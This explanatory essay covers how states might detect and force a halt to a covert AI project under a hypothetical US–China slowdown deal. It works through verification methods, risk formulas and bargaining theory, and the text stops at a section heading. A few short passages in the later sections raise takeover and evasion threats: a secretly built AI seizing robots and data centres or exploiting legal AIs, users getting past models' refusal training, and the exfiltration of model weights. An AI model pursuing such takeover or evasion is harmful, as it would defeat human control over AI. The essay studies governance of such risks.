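# Forcing a Rival to Shut Down a Covert AI Project

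## Covert AI projects and what it means to force one to stop

A covert AI project is AI development that a state hides from other states in breach of an agreement or a limit it has declared. A forced shutdown happens when others detect such a project and bring it to a halt against the wishes of the state that owns it. They may use threats, bargaining, sabotage or an armed attack.

Both ideas come out of a debate about whether the major powers could agree to slow the development of artificial intelligence. Supporters of an agreement fear that AI systems will escape human control, or that whoever builds the strongest ones first will gain overwhelming power. Doubters say a government could sign, keep some computer chips in a secret building, and carry on while its rivals complied. No treaty limits AI development today, so claims about what would happen if a state were caught breaking one rest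 on models, analogies with other weapons, and argument. Much of the English-language writing uses China as its example of a cheat, but the United States could also hide a project, and it has more chips to do it with.

### Why a large AI project is hard to hide

To train a frontier AI model (one of the most capable of its time), developers run an enormous number of calculations over text, images and other data, and adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model's output improves. Ordinary processors are far too slow for this, so developers wire together thousands of specialised chips that each do many calculations at once. Analysts usually measure computing capacity, or "compute", in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper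 that had not yet been peer reviewed, defines "large-scale" use as thousands of AI chips running for several months.

A secret AI project still needs chips after it has trained a model. Running the model, which engineers call inference, takes compute every time somebody uses it, and researchers also need compute for experiments to find better methods. The project therefore cannot borrow chips for one training run and then return them.

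All this hardware leaves traces. The largest data centres are the size of small cities and use whole power plants' worth of electricity, according to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Infrared cameras on satellites can detect the heat from the chips. The supply chain also depends on very few companies. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, and a single Dutch firm makes the lithography machines needed for the finest ones. There are few large buyers, too. When the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer spent roughly $180 million on two data centres, only four other companies in China held that many chips, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

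Still, inspectors would miss some chips. Smugglers have carried export-controlled Nvidia chips into China and don't keep records of buyers that inspectors could check. Owners retire old chips without recording where they went. A state with its own chip factories could misreport what they produce. Estimates of the share of the world's AI chips that could stay hidden under a serious inspection regime run to about 1 or 1.5 percent, which may still be a great many chips.

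Covert projects may not always be large enough to detect by their size. Chips and training methods improve every year, and Alexander expects that a dangerous model, which today takes a city-sized data centre, could eventually need only the sort of hardware a university owns. Anyone could then be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

### How states would check

Baker and colleagues divide an inspector's work into two jobs. The first is to verify that declared compute, meaning chips whose location and use are open to the other parties' inspection, is doing what its owner claims. The second is to verify that there is no large undeclared use, either during the idle hours of a known data centre or in a secret one. A covert project could run in either place, though most discussion concerns secret data centres.

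Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of evidence for these jobs. Security features inside the chips could log what the chips do. Devices outside the chips could tap the data passing between them or measure their power use, so that inspectors could compare the readings with the declared work. The other three layers rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and espionage. A power meter in a declared building can't measure activity in an undeclared one, so the search for secret sites relies more on tracing each chip from factory to owner, suppliers' records, satellite pictures, and people who reveal what they know.

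Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who favours a US–China deal, thinks verification is feasible and cheap. In his interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars. Baker and colleagues are more guarded. They found plausible answers to every obstacle they identified, but they expect cheats to get round the chip-based and device-based layers until much more research is done. The human layers could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

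For a shutdown, the most important property of a verification method is whether it works without the suspect's cooperation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods this way. Satellite imagery, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers need little or no permission from the suspect. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers require its consent, while location trackers and automatic reporting need chip makers' help in advance. A state with something to hide can refuse inspections, leaving its accusers with only the methods that need no permission. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop such unilateral ways of monitoring compute.

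### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario also known as Plan A and released by the American nonprofit AI Futures Project in July 2026, raised the shutdown question in more detail than any other scenario. In it, the United States proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. Both declare their chips, admit each other's inspectors and pause new training runs. Research restarts in 2030, slowly and almost entirely in public. The parties pause again in 2035, when AI matches top human experts. Superintelligence (AI well beyond the best humans) arrives around 2040, when it would otherwise have come in 2030. Axios' *First look* described the central request as a "verified slowdown". *AI 2040* presents the scenario as "a recommendation, not a prediction", and the AI Futures Project does not expect governments to follow it. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports that the nonprofit puts the odds of the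 scenario happening at 3 to 15 percent, while Rodriguez and Cox give 5 to 20 percent. In a side branch of the scenario, China runs a covert project.

That branch puzzled one reader in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, who asked why a hidden project would need more than ten years for work that racing companies would finish in about one. Someone on the AI Futures Project's side replied that a hidden project would have far less compute, and that by 2040 the parties could be very confident that no covert project existed, because lie detectors and better monitoring would have exposed it. That may be right, but the reply doesn't explain how a covert project would be stopped once it was found. Another reader did address this, for a different scenario in which governments had already dismantled the chip industry. He gave espionage a better than 70 percent chance of uncovering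 a covert project, and thought the others would then "very likely" bomb it. He had no data behind either estimate, but he did estimate the chance of finding the project separately from the chance of stopping it.

### From suspicion to a halt

Writers often run five steps together: suspicion, detection, proof that persuades others, a decision to act, and an actual halt.

Suspicion starts when activity does not match what has been declared. Wasil and colleagues give the example of a region that suddenly imports far more AI chips than its declared facilities could use. Another example would be a remote site that draws too much electricity for its stated purpose. Many innocent explanations are still possible at this point, and most suspicions presumably come to nothing.

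Detection means that the accusing state's own analysts are satisfied that a particular site houses a forbidden project. This is harder than spotting a data centre, because heat and power readings can show that a building is full of running computers but are poor evidence of what the computers are doing. Wasil and colleagues also caution that coarse energy measurements may catch only large violations. To tell secret AI training from weather modelling, for example, the accuser probably needs an informant or access to the machines. Wasil and colleagues want the warning to be "early" enough that the violator has not yet gained a meaningful advantage, since later detection leaves the accuser with a bigger problem.

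A government that discovers a covert project may also need to convince other governments that it exists. Washington might be certain about a Chinese site, or Beijing about an American one, but have no evidence it could show a third country without exposing the agent or intercepted call that revealed the site. Baker and colleagues list the difficulty third parties have in verifying intelligence as one of its weaknesses. The accused government will deny everything and may try to mislead inspectors by showing them a different building. How much proof the accuser needs depends on what it wants to do. An embargo requires other suppliers to join, so the accuser must persuade them. A state that intends to act alone doesn't need to persuade anyone if it is willing to accept the diplomatic damage.

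Deciding to act is a political matter, and it is slow unless leaders have agreed on a response beforehand. A commenter on Plan A wrote a satire about this delay, though it involves a lenient regulator and a suspicious new training method rather than a hidden site. American officials spend weeks in talks with their foreign counterparts while rival companies copy the method. A worrying technical report appears a month later, and the agency takes another month to reach the President, who is busy with a war and an environmental conference. The delay is believable, and with a covert project the same meeting would carry the risk of a trade war or a real war. Verification researchers have mostly not studied this stage, and Wasil and colleagues list the response to a discovered violation as a subject for future work.

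The project may keep running even after the decision. An embargo doesn't remove the chips a site already has, and an attack can miss a second site that nobody knew about.

Keeping the steps separate matters because their chances of success multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four moves from suspicion to halt has an 80 percent chance of success, given that the one before it succeeded. The chance of completing all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. Starting from detection, three moves remain, and the chance is about 51 percent, so even someone fairly confident about each step would have only about an even chance of success. The delays also add up. If each move takes three months, the project gets nine more months of work after it is detected. Real events may not follow this sequence. A nervous state might bomb the project on suspicion alone, and a state that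 is caught might give in at the first accusation.

### What counts as a halt

"Shut down" can mean several things, so estimates of how likely or quick a shutdown would be are hard to interpret without a definition.

The weakest meaning of "stopping" is that work has paused. The owner switches off the machines, perhaps lets inspectors confirm it, and keeps everything. This is the easiest concession to extract and to reverse, since the owner can switch the machines back on the day the inspectors leave.

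In a firmer version, the owner surrenders the chips or somebody destroys them. That removes the capacity to continue, and it is hard to get many new chips without attracting notice. But to judge whether the surrender is complete, outsiders need a decent estimate of how many chips the project had, and the project was covert because they lacked one.

The strictest version also accounts for the model weights and the staff. In the lawful data centres of Plan A, guards would search people for USB drives, and engineers would keep outgoing connections too slow to copy out the weight files. A covert site would have had no foreign guards before its discovery, so its owner could have put copies anywhere. Running a copy of an existing model also takes far fewer chips than training a new one. Hamamoto notes in his account of Plan A that nobody can take back a leaked algorithm, whereas a giant data centre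 can be switched off. The engineers also know much of the method from memory. One participant in the Plan A discussion, who wanted to dismantle the chip industry, proposed dispersing its teams so that their shared know-how would fade. For a covert project, inspectors could at best learn who had worked on it, interview them, and keep track of where they went next.

The method used to force a shutdown affects what it can achieve. Missiles can wreck chips and the buildings around them, but they don't affect a copy of the weights in another city. Obtaining the project's files and the names of its staff requires cooperation from the owner, who by definition does not want a forced shutdown.

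### Threats, bargains and force

Deterrence is a threat meant to keep a state from starting something, while compellence is a threat meant to make it stop or undo what it is already doing. The parties to an AI agreement practise deterrence if they announce when they sign it that any state caught training in secret will lose its supply of imported chips. If they find a secret site, halt chip deliveries and promise to resume them when the site closes, they are practising compellence. The penalty is the same, but a government that closes a site after an ultimatum gives way in public, whereas one that never starts a project can claim it never wanted one. By the time anyone finds a covert project, deterrence has failed, at least against that state and for that project.

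Either kind of threat depends on some form of power. Bargaining power is what a coalition can offer or withhold, such as trade, chips, finance, diplomatic recognition or concessions on some other dispute. For example, a coalition could promise to let the caught state buy more chips for its declared data centres if it closes the undeclared one. Hard power is the ability to disable or destroy the project, for instance by a cyberattack that ruins a training run. DatacenterDynamics' *Former Google CEO suggests building data centers in remote locations* describes a proposal for mutual sabotage, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), that extends to physical strikes on data centres and their supply chains. In practice, the two kinds of power mix. A state that threatens to bomb a site unless its owner shuts it by Friday is bargaining with hard power, which it doesn't use if the owner complies.

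Once other states have detected a covert AI project, the questions are how likely it is that they could shut it down and how long that would take, since the project would keep working in the meantime.

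## How assuming a shutdown changes projections of a covert project's progress

The AI Futures Project's modellers think a covert project under Plan A would have about a 10 percent chance of reaching top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) undetected before 2040. The group uses this term for AI at least as good as top human experts in virtually every profession.

The 10 percent figure counts only projects that nobody finds. It leaves out a project that inspectors discover in 2035 with three years of work left, whether or not the project then stops. So 10 percent is the whole risk only if every detected project stops in time. Otherwise the risk is higher, though the modellers don't say by how much in their public comments.

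The full model is in two supplements to the scenario, one on covert projects and the other on takeoff, the climb from AI that automates coding to superintelligence. Hamamoto credits Brendan Halstead, one of Plan A's six authors, with leading the covert-project work. The group has also explained the model in posts and replies to readers, giving its main inputs and results but no probability that a detected project would stop and no estimate of how long stopping it would take. The group admits that many of its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains very uncertain.

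### What goes into the model

A member of the AI Futures Project described the method as combining a model of secret sites with a model of AI progress. Roughly, the first estimates how much computing power a state could hide, and the second estimates how fast a project could advance with it.

The first input is chips. In the main estimate, China starts diverting AI chips a year before the deal, and both China's diversion and the United States' verification are carried out competently. Once the deal begins, inspectors watch the chip factories, so the project has to rely mostly on chips hidden beforehand.

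The projections also depend on how advanced AI is when the deal starts. In the scenario, the deal begins about a year before the "automated coder", an AI that can take over the programming in AI research. One author thinks covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal started at that milestone or later. In the scenario's timeline for an unslowed race, as Hamamoto reports it, the automated coder arrives in early 2030 and makes research on AI software five times faster than today. TED-AI follows late the same year, with a speed-up of 250 times, and superintelligence comes in early 2031. A state that hides its chips before these advances has to make them all using only those chips, while a state that hides them partway through already has AI researchers that can work on the rest without tiring.

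The covert project also needs methods, and it can read about many of them because almost all AI research in Plan A's scenario is public. Plan A accepts this on the view that algorithms will spread whatever governments do. It has regulators push progress towards bigger training runs and away from cleverer methods, since a covert project can copy a published idea but not a data centre. Some methods are hard to copy even when research is public. A huge library of training exercises doesn't fit in a paper the way a new model architecture does, and some techniques work only at a scale that a hidden site can't reach.

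It is less clear that regulators could slow the development of new algorithms. Romeo Dean and his co-authors argue that companies will invest less in new algorithms if they have to publish them. But according to a participant in the AI Futures Project discussion, Dean conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation, because openness might not discourage research enough.

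A covert project would also want to use the legal AIs. By the mid-2030s these match top human experts, and they could do a lot of research for anyone able to use them unnoticed. Plan A expects monitoring of AI use to make that very hard. A commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion was less sure. He noted that Plan A's transparency document acknowledges that a cheater could hide research in ordinary-looking traffic, and he thought users could get around the models' training to refuse. If he is right, a covert project could move faster than its hidden chips alone would allow.

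### How many chips could China hide?

The published figures look inconsistent partly because some are percentages and others are counts of chips. The counts are in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calculates by dividing a chip's on-paper speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an Nvidia H100 (1,979 trillion operations per second). A secret site full of mismatched, smuggled chips would probably fall short of its on-paper speed.

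The comparison below uses the scenario's total for world AI compute at the start of 2029, about 200 million H100e.

| Published figure | What it describes | H100e | Share of 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1.4 percent | 80 percent interval for what China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence | 200,000 to 2.8 million | 0.1 to 1.4% |
| 1.5 million H100e | Median of that estimate, before any allowance for detection | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
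| About 500,000 H100e | The side branch in which China runs a covert project | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| No more than about 1 percent | What each side believes the other could be hiding after the deal's first year | Up to 2 million | Up to 1% |
| 1.5 percent | The untracked share in the Astral Codex Ten account | 3 million | 1.5% |

Most of these estimates agree fairly well. The median lies in the middle of the interval, and the Astral Codex Ten figure is just above the top, so that figure is best read as a pessimistic case. The side branch differs most, giving the covert project only a third of the median number of chips. The authors' comments don't explain why. Some chips may have been lost to detection, which the median doesn't account for, or the authors may have just wanted a modest number for a story.

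The world total also changes over time. Hamamoto reports that the scenario equates 0.001 percent of world compute with about 2,800 H100e, which implies a total of about 280 million. That figure is presumably for later in 2029, after factories had delivered more chips. With that total, the 80 percent interval runs from 280,000 to 3.9 million H100e, and the median falls to 0.54 percent of the total. The scenario and its supplements were still being revised in late September 2026, so none of these numbers is final.

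One author also said that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading labs had before the deal. For the branch's project, with 500,000 H100e, that implies the leading labs had 15 million. For the median project, it implies they had 45 million, nearly half of the roughly 100 million that the scenario devotes to AI research worldwide, which sounds more like several labs combined. The branch's project has 1/200 of all research compute, so a ratio is unclear unless it states what is being compared.

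These estimates are all about Chinese cheating under American scrutiny. The authors' comments give no figure for American cheating under Chinese scrutiny. Whether the United States could hide a larger share of its chips would depend on what Chinese inspectors and spies could see.

### Why the covert project takes so long

The reader who was puzzled by the covert branch inferred that the hidden project would reach TED-AI in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044. The AI Futures Project attributed this slow pace to the hidden project's shortage of compute. With fewer chips, it can test fewer ideas and run fewer AI researchers.

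If progress slowed in strict proportion to compute, a project with a thirtieth of the chips would take 30 years to do one year's work. The branch implies about 13 years from 2030, which is plausible if the project also benefits from public research. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post also reports that the hidden share of compute would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI.

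But the branch has a third of the median number of chips. With the median 1.5 million H100e, the project would reach TED-AI in a little over four years, or about 2034, if speed rose in proportion to compute. If speed rose only with the square root of compute, it would take seven and a half years, until around 2037. Neither rule comes from the scenario's own model, which may well respond less to extra chips. Still, both dates fall before 2040, so a median project might get there in time if nobody interfered. In that case, detection would be a large part of the reason the published risk is only 10 percent. Someone on the AI Futures Project's side said that inspectors would very likely detect even a project the size of the one in the branch, though with less confidence than if they had the scenario's later lie detectors and monitoring tools.

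### What a failed shutdown adds

To include the projects that others find, let U be the chance that a covert project reaches the milestone undetected. Let D be the chance that others find it first when it would otherwise have got there, and let q be the chance that a shutdown then succeeds in time. The total risk is

Total risk = U + D(1 − q)

D differs from the overall chance of detection because it excludes cases where inspectors find a project that was never going to reach TED-AI by 2040. Stopping such a project wouldn't change the result.

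The authors estimate U at 0.10 but give no value for D in their comments, so the 0.30 used here is an invented example. If a shutdown always works, q is 1 and the risk stays at 10 percent. If it works half the time, the risk is 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.5, or 25 percent. If it never works, the risk is 40 percent. The table adds a smaller and a larger value of D, both also invented.

| Value of D | Shutdown always works (q = 1) | Works half the time (q = 0.5) | Never works (q = 0) |
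|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 12.5% | 15% |
| 0.30 | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| 0.60 | 10% | 40% | 70% |

So the shutdown assumption could matter a little or a great deal, and the 10 percent figure is consistent with either. If covert projects are so slow that few would reach TED-AI by 2040, D is small and a failed shutdown makes little difference. If they are fast but easy to detect, D is large and most of the safety comes from being able to stop them.

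In the formula, the benefit of better inspection also depends on how often shutdowns work. Suppose new satellites catch projects that would have stayed hidden, halving U to 0.05 and raising D to 0.35. With a perfect shutdown, the risk falls from 10 to 5 percent. With a shutdown that works half the time, it falls only from 25 to 22.5 percent. If nobody can stop a detected project, the risk stays at 40 percent, though governments could still use the advance warning to prepare.

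The paper estimates a chance of about 50 percent that the deal collapses or badly degrades by the same point. Adding this to the risk from covert projects would be a mistake because it could count the same event twice. A state that refuses to close a discovered site has probably wrecked the deal already.

### The cost of delay

A shutdown that works eventually may still come too late. Suppose the work left when others discover a project is spread evenly between zero and five years. If a halt takes one year, the fifth of projects with less than a year to go will finish anyway. Then q is 0.8 even if every halt eventually succeeds, and with the invented D of 0.30, the total risk is 16 percent.

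In general, for halts that take up to five years,

q = e(1 − T/5)

where T is the time to a halt in years and e is the chance that the halt ever happens. With T = 1 and e = 0.8, q is 0.64 and the risk is about 21 percent. If a halt is certain but takes three years, the risk is 28 percent. If it takes a month, the risk is only half a percentage point above the minimum. Past confrontations over hidden weapons lasted anywhere from days to years, so the choice of T matters a lot.

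This calculation assumes that the project continues at its old pace, which could be too optimistic. Once the project is exposed, the state no longer needs to restrict itself to hidden chips. It could expel the inspectors and use its declared data centres for the project. According to Hamamoto, the parties in Plan A agree to give China 20 percent of world compute. That would be 40 million of the 200 million H100e in early 2029, or 80 times what the covert project in the branch has. Even if the switch only doubled the project's speed, two fifths of projects would finish during a one-year delay instead of one fifth, and the risk would rise to 22 percent. Plan A calls for each side to be able to destroy the other's declared chips, partly to prevent such a switch.

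On the other hand, inspectors might find most projects early. Chips going missing before the deal could be easier to notice than an inconspicuous building five years later. If the project in the branch were discovered in 2030 with 13 years of work left, the other states could argue about it for six years and still stop it in time, provided it didn't speed up. Diplomatic delays are less dangerous when covert projects progress slowly, so the estimate of hidden compute affects how effective a shutdown has to be. If that estimate is too low, the project would take less time than projected, and other states would have less time to stop it.

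### What survives a halt

If the owner can restart the project, a halt only delays it. Suppose inspectors find a site in 2034, when the project needs four more years of work. The owner closes the site for two years, then quietly restarts the project elsewhere and finishes in 2040 instead of 2038. In the formula, q should include only halts that last long enough to matter.

A covert project needs working chips to restart. One commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion thought most AI chips would break after about five years of use, and he couldn't remember the supplement addressing this. If he is right, a 13-year project would last more than twice as long as most of its original chips. The owner could hide spares or run the chips more gently, but either would slow the work further.

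Algorithmic methods are much harder to take away than chips. A member of the AI Futures Project imagined a covert project with 100,000 AI chips (GPUs) in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. By 2040 in this scenario, better algorithms let the project get the same result with 10 to 100 times less compute. If foreign agents then destroyed 90,000 of the chips, a tenfold gain in efficiency would let the remaining 10,000 do roughly what all 100,000 could do at the start, and the project would still have its experienced staff.

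The calculation overestimates the project's progress if its methods work only on large clusters, as many do. But it shows why destroying 90 percent of the hardware may not remove 90 percent of the danger, especially late in the project.

The weights matter more as the model becomes more capable. Losing them means repeating a training run, which is a smaller loss than losing the years of research behind it. A copy of a mediocre model is of little use when anybody can legally use a better one. If the model can already do AI research by itself, a hidden copy would let the project resume with much of its workforce intact. This is another reason why a halt in year two of a project is worth more than the same halt in year ten.

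### Whether to start at all

The calculations so far assume that a state starts a covert project. The overall risk is their result multiplied by s, the chance that a state starts one. In the invented example, if s is 0.5 and q, the chance that a shutdown works, is also 0.5, the overall risk is 12.5 percent. Raising q to 0.9 cuts it to 6.5 percent. If the higher chance of a shutdown also deters some leaders, so that s drops to 0.3, the risk falls to 3.9 percent.

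A government considering a covert project could make a similar calculation. In the example, the project has a 40 percent chance of success if nobody can stop it and a 10 percent chance if a shutdown always works. At 40 percent, the project is worth attempting if success is worth more than two and a half times the project's cost, but at 10 percent, success has to be worth more than ten times the cost, even before counting any punishment. The threat of a shutdown deters the government only if the government believes it, so a secret ability to disable the site might stop the project but wouldn't deter anyone.

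Participants in the AI Futures Project discussion disagreed about how tempting cheating would be. One expected neither the United States nor China to try it in a world frightened enough to sign a deal to limit AI. Another replied that fear doesn't remove the incentive. He argued that each government gains an advantage over the other by building AI somewhat more powerful than is good for both, so if they are very afraid, they will agree on a lower limit and then cheat on that. The first answered that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when they would gain by breaking them. Neither offered evidence, though the second did explain why a frightened state might cheat. If the second is right, the parties can't rely on shared fear and need a way to make cheating fail.

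A credible threat might also change the kind of project a state builds. Leaders who expect an attack could split the chips among several small sites and tell fewer people. The project would then run more slowly but be harder to find, so some of the risk would move from D back to U.

### The deadline for the declared projects

The shutdown assumption also affects how long the law-abiding projects can wait. In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander assumes that China has hidden 1.5 percent of its compute and is training the most dangerous military AI it can. Since this would take more than a decade to produce results, he concludes that the parties should get what they want from the slowdown before then. He doesn't consider finding the project and shutting it down, so how long the parties can wait depends on the covert project's progress.

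If the covert project reaches TED-AI in 2043 and the declared projects resume their advance in 2040, as the inferred dates suggest, the declared projects have a three-year margin. Under the faster guess from earlier, a covert project with the median number of chips reaches TED-AI in about 2037. To keep the same margin, the declared projects would have to resume in 2034, which would eliminate the scenario's entire 2035–2040 pause for safety research.

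If the parties could reliably shut down the covert projects they found, they would need to worry only about the ones they couldn't find. A known covert project would no longer limit how long they could wait. Alexander also expects the deal to weaken and the technology to get cheaper, so they still couldn't wait forever.

The reader who worked out the 2043 date worried that a long pause would use up the leading country's lead. The AI Futures Project is confident that better detection will have ruled out covert projects by 2040, but that resolves his concern only if inspectors find nothing. If they find a covert site in 2038, the 2043 deadline applies again unless somebody can close the site.

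Another participant in that discussion, writing about a full global halt, argued that hidden compute could shrink over the years. New leaders and staff might reveal the secret, hiding chips might become more shameful, owners might sell their chips to a buy-back programme, and intelligence agencies would keep looking. If hidden compute shrank faster than the covert project improved its methods, waiting would become safer each year.

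A covert project's advantage also depends on what the declared projects do in the meantime. A member of the AI Futures Project thought that a covert project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A but might gain a lot under a full halt. In Plan A, world compute reaches 60 billion H100e in 2034, according to Hamamoto, so a hidden 500,000 would be one part in 120,000. A commenter argued that a covert project would instead gain more under Plan A, because a secretly built smarter AI could plan how to seize a few percent of the world's many robots and giant data centres, whereas after a full halt it would have to build an industry from scratch in plain view. Critics of Plan A also worry that if the deal broke down, all the chips it had restrained would make a race faster.

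The commenter's argument is stronger if the hidden AI is far ahead. An AI slightly better than the legal ones would probably lose to their enormous numbers, but a much better one might find a way to use the legal AIs. So if a shutdown fails, the declared projects' many AIs offer some protection, but mainly while the covert project's lead is small. The parties could also lift their own limits and race ahead with their far larger stock of chips. That might beat the covert project, but it would start the race they had signed the deal to avoid.

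### If a better algorithm needs fewer chips

All these estimates depend on AI continuing to need a lot of hardware. A commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion thinks it probably won't, because he expects researchers who can publish freely to discover an algorithm efficient enough for superhuman AI on modest machines. He cites the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who has predicted that once such an approach is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could probably train superintelligence from scratch.

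Another reader made the point by comparing the project's chips with the human brain. He took the brain's processing power to be about one petaFLOP (a thousand trillion operations) per second, although such figures are rough guesses. By the Epoch AI definition, a median covert project's 1.5 million H100e can do about three million petaFLOP per second on paper. The project would therefore already have the raw processing power of about three million brains, and would lack only a method that used its chips as well as the brain uses its cells.

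One of Plan A's authors replied that sudden architectural improvements that work with far less compute than leading labs use have been rare. He added that people have long tried to come up with brain-like designs without success, which suggests that the problem is hard. He would worry more if someone showed that much more effort would go into the search under Plan A, and he allowed that advances in neuroscience might make the search easier. Plan A is also meant to slow work on algorithms. A commenter more sympathetic to the plan estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, so a small lab could make little use of it.

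The past record is decent evidence against a breakthrough in any given year, but weaker evidence about the scenario's 2030s, which would have huge numbers of AIs as good as top human researchers. Another critic thinks these AIs would produce superintelligence within a few years, regardless of the rules. The author replied that legal AI research would be regulated and open to view, so nobody could easily put the AIs to work on a forbidden method. This reply is stronger against a deliberate secret effort than against an accidental discovery in permitted research, because everyone could then read about the discovery.

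The commenter who raised the objection would rather restrict publication. He wants security clearances for researchers, penalties for spreading advanced methods, and Chinese and American officials in each other's labs. A participant pointed out that both governments would then learn of any dangerous algorithm and could run it in secret. A member of the AI Futures Project objected that limits on speech would also make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post takes a middle position, arguing that some cheap measures could slow the spread of capable hardware and methods, but that stopping it entirely might require "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or slower economic growth.

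A small cluster is hard to shut down because it is hard to find. Suppose a new algorithm raised U from 0.10 to 0.40 and left inspectors with almost nothing to find, so D was close to zero. The total risk would then be about 40 percent whether q was 0 or 1, since nobody can bomb, sanction or bargain over a site they don't know about.

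## Bargaining theory: when a state that has been caught gives way

The calculations so far assumed a value for the chance that a shutdown works in time. Political scientists have spent decades studying why governments give way to some threats and fight over others, and their work might help estimate that chance. Almost all of them had armies, territory or nuclear weapons in mind, so applying their work to a covert AI project is an inference from general theory, and some features of AI fit that theory badly.

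### Why stopping a project is harder than deterring one

The word "compellence" comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He argues that compellence is harder than deterrence, in part because the state that wants to compel has to act first, whereas a state that wants to deter an invasion can lay a minefield and wait. In his analogy, a driver who parks across a road leaves the other driver to decide whether to crash, but a driver who wants the parked car to move has to come at it too fast to stop and hope that the man inside can start his engine in time.

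A state that is already running an AI project can defy a demand to stop just by carrying on. The demand can still be fairly simple. Schelling notes that if the activity is distinct, like spy flights, the target just has to do none of it. A demand to close a particular data centre is of that kind, but a demand to stop secret AI research isn't, because nobody can say exactly what counts as such research.

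The coalition often has to start the punishment before the target gives way and continue until it does, because starting is the only convincing proof of intent. So the coalition needs a punishment that it can bear for as long as the pressure takes to work. It also needs a deadline that gives the target enough time to comply but not so much that it has no reason to act.

The coalition must also be able to stop the punishment once the owner complies, or the owner has no reason to comply. Schelling recalls a film in which a pirate holds a knife to a captive's throat to learn where the money is, until his mate points out that a dead man can't tell them. A coalition that wants a project's weight files and staff lists has a similar problem with missiles, which could destroy them.

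Slow pressure avoids some of this. In June 1945, French troops occupied part of northern Italy against American wishes and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as hostile. President Truman cut off supplies to the French army, which depended on them completely, until it withdrew. A chip embargo would put less pressure on a covert project with its own stockpile of chips. It would mostly hurt the owning state's other industries, and the project could keep running while the government decided how much that mattered.

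Pressure also makes compliance more embarrassing. Schelling thought the bombing of North Vietnam might have made its government want to comply more, while making it more damaging to be seen complying. Private or vague demands can help, but only up to a point with AI, because inspectors would still need to confirm the halt. The officials who feel the pressure may not be the ones who run the project, so a finance minister who wants the sanctions lifted might still have to persuade the security services.

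### Two decisions

A simple inequality describes the owner's choice. Let p be the chance that the coalition carries out its threat, H the harm that would do, B the concession on offer for stopping, V the project's value to its owner, and E the cost of the later demands that giving way would invite. The owner stops if

pH + B > V + E

With invented values of H = 200, B = 10, V = 100 and E = 20, the owner stops only if p is above 0.55, which means it must think punishment is more likely than not.

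The coalition has its own choice to make. Let s be the chance that its action works, L the loss it would avoid, and K the cost of acting, including retaliation. It acts only if

sL > K

If s = 0.5 and L = 300, the coalition expects to gain 150 by acting. It will act if it expects to lose 120 in the process, but not if it expects to lose 200. In the second case the threat is empty, and an owner that knows this can treat p as zero, whether H is 200 or 2,000. An owner can therefore protect its project by becoming better at retaliation, without hiding or defending the site any better.

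The owner might also expect punishment with probability r even if it complies. The threat of punishment then gives it a reason to stop only to the extent that p exceeds r, and the condition becomes (p − r)H + B > V + E. The table changes one thing at a time.

| Change to the example | Chance of punishment needed if the owner refuses |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Concession of 60 instead of 10 | 30% |
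| Owner expects no later demands (E = 0) | 45% |
| 20 percent chance of punishment despite compliance (r = 0.2) | 75% |
| Project worth 200 instead of 100 | 105%, so no threat of this size works |

An extra concession of 50 has the same effect here as the coalition making its threat harsher by raising H from 200 to about 367. Governments tend to dislike such concessions because they reward the state that cheated.

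### Threats that the owner doesn't believe

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the observation that war is costly, so there should nearly always be a deal that both sides prefer to it. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, the first has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each state 10. The first state expects 50 from a war and the second expects 30, so both would prefer any split that gives the first between 50 and 70.

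Fearon finds two main reasons why rational governments still fail to reach such deals. One is that each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and a motive to lie about it. The other is that both sides may be unable to commit to keeping a promise.

The first problem can make the negotiation in the example fail. The coalition will act if the cost of acting is below 150. Suppose the cost is 120, so the threat is real, but the owner knows only that the cost is between 50 and 250, with every value equally likely. The owner therefore puts p at 0.5. That is just short of 0.55, so the owner carries on and the coalition attacks, though both would have done better with a halt.

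The coalition can't fix this by announcing its true cost, because a coalition that was bluffing would announce the same figure. In Fearon's example from July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats against Serbia. But Germany's secretary of state had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. A signal is convincing only if a bluffer wouldn't want to send it. Mobilising troops and staking a leader's reputation are signals of this kind, but they also make war more likely.

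A state can lose an advantage by revealing it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put its chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan couldn't correct the Russians by explaining its plans without spoiling them. A coalition that has secretly broken into a covert project's computers would be in a worse position. Japan's army would still have been good after the Russians learned about it, but the project's owner can close a hole in its network within hours of learning about it.

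### Fear of the next demand

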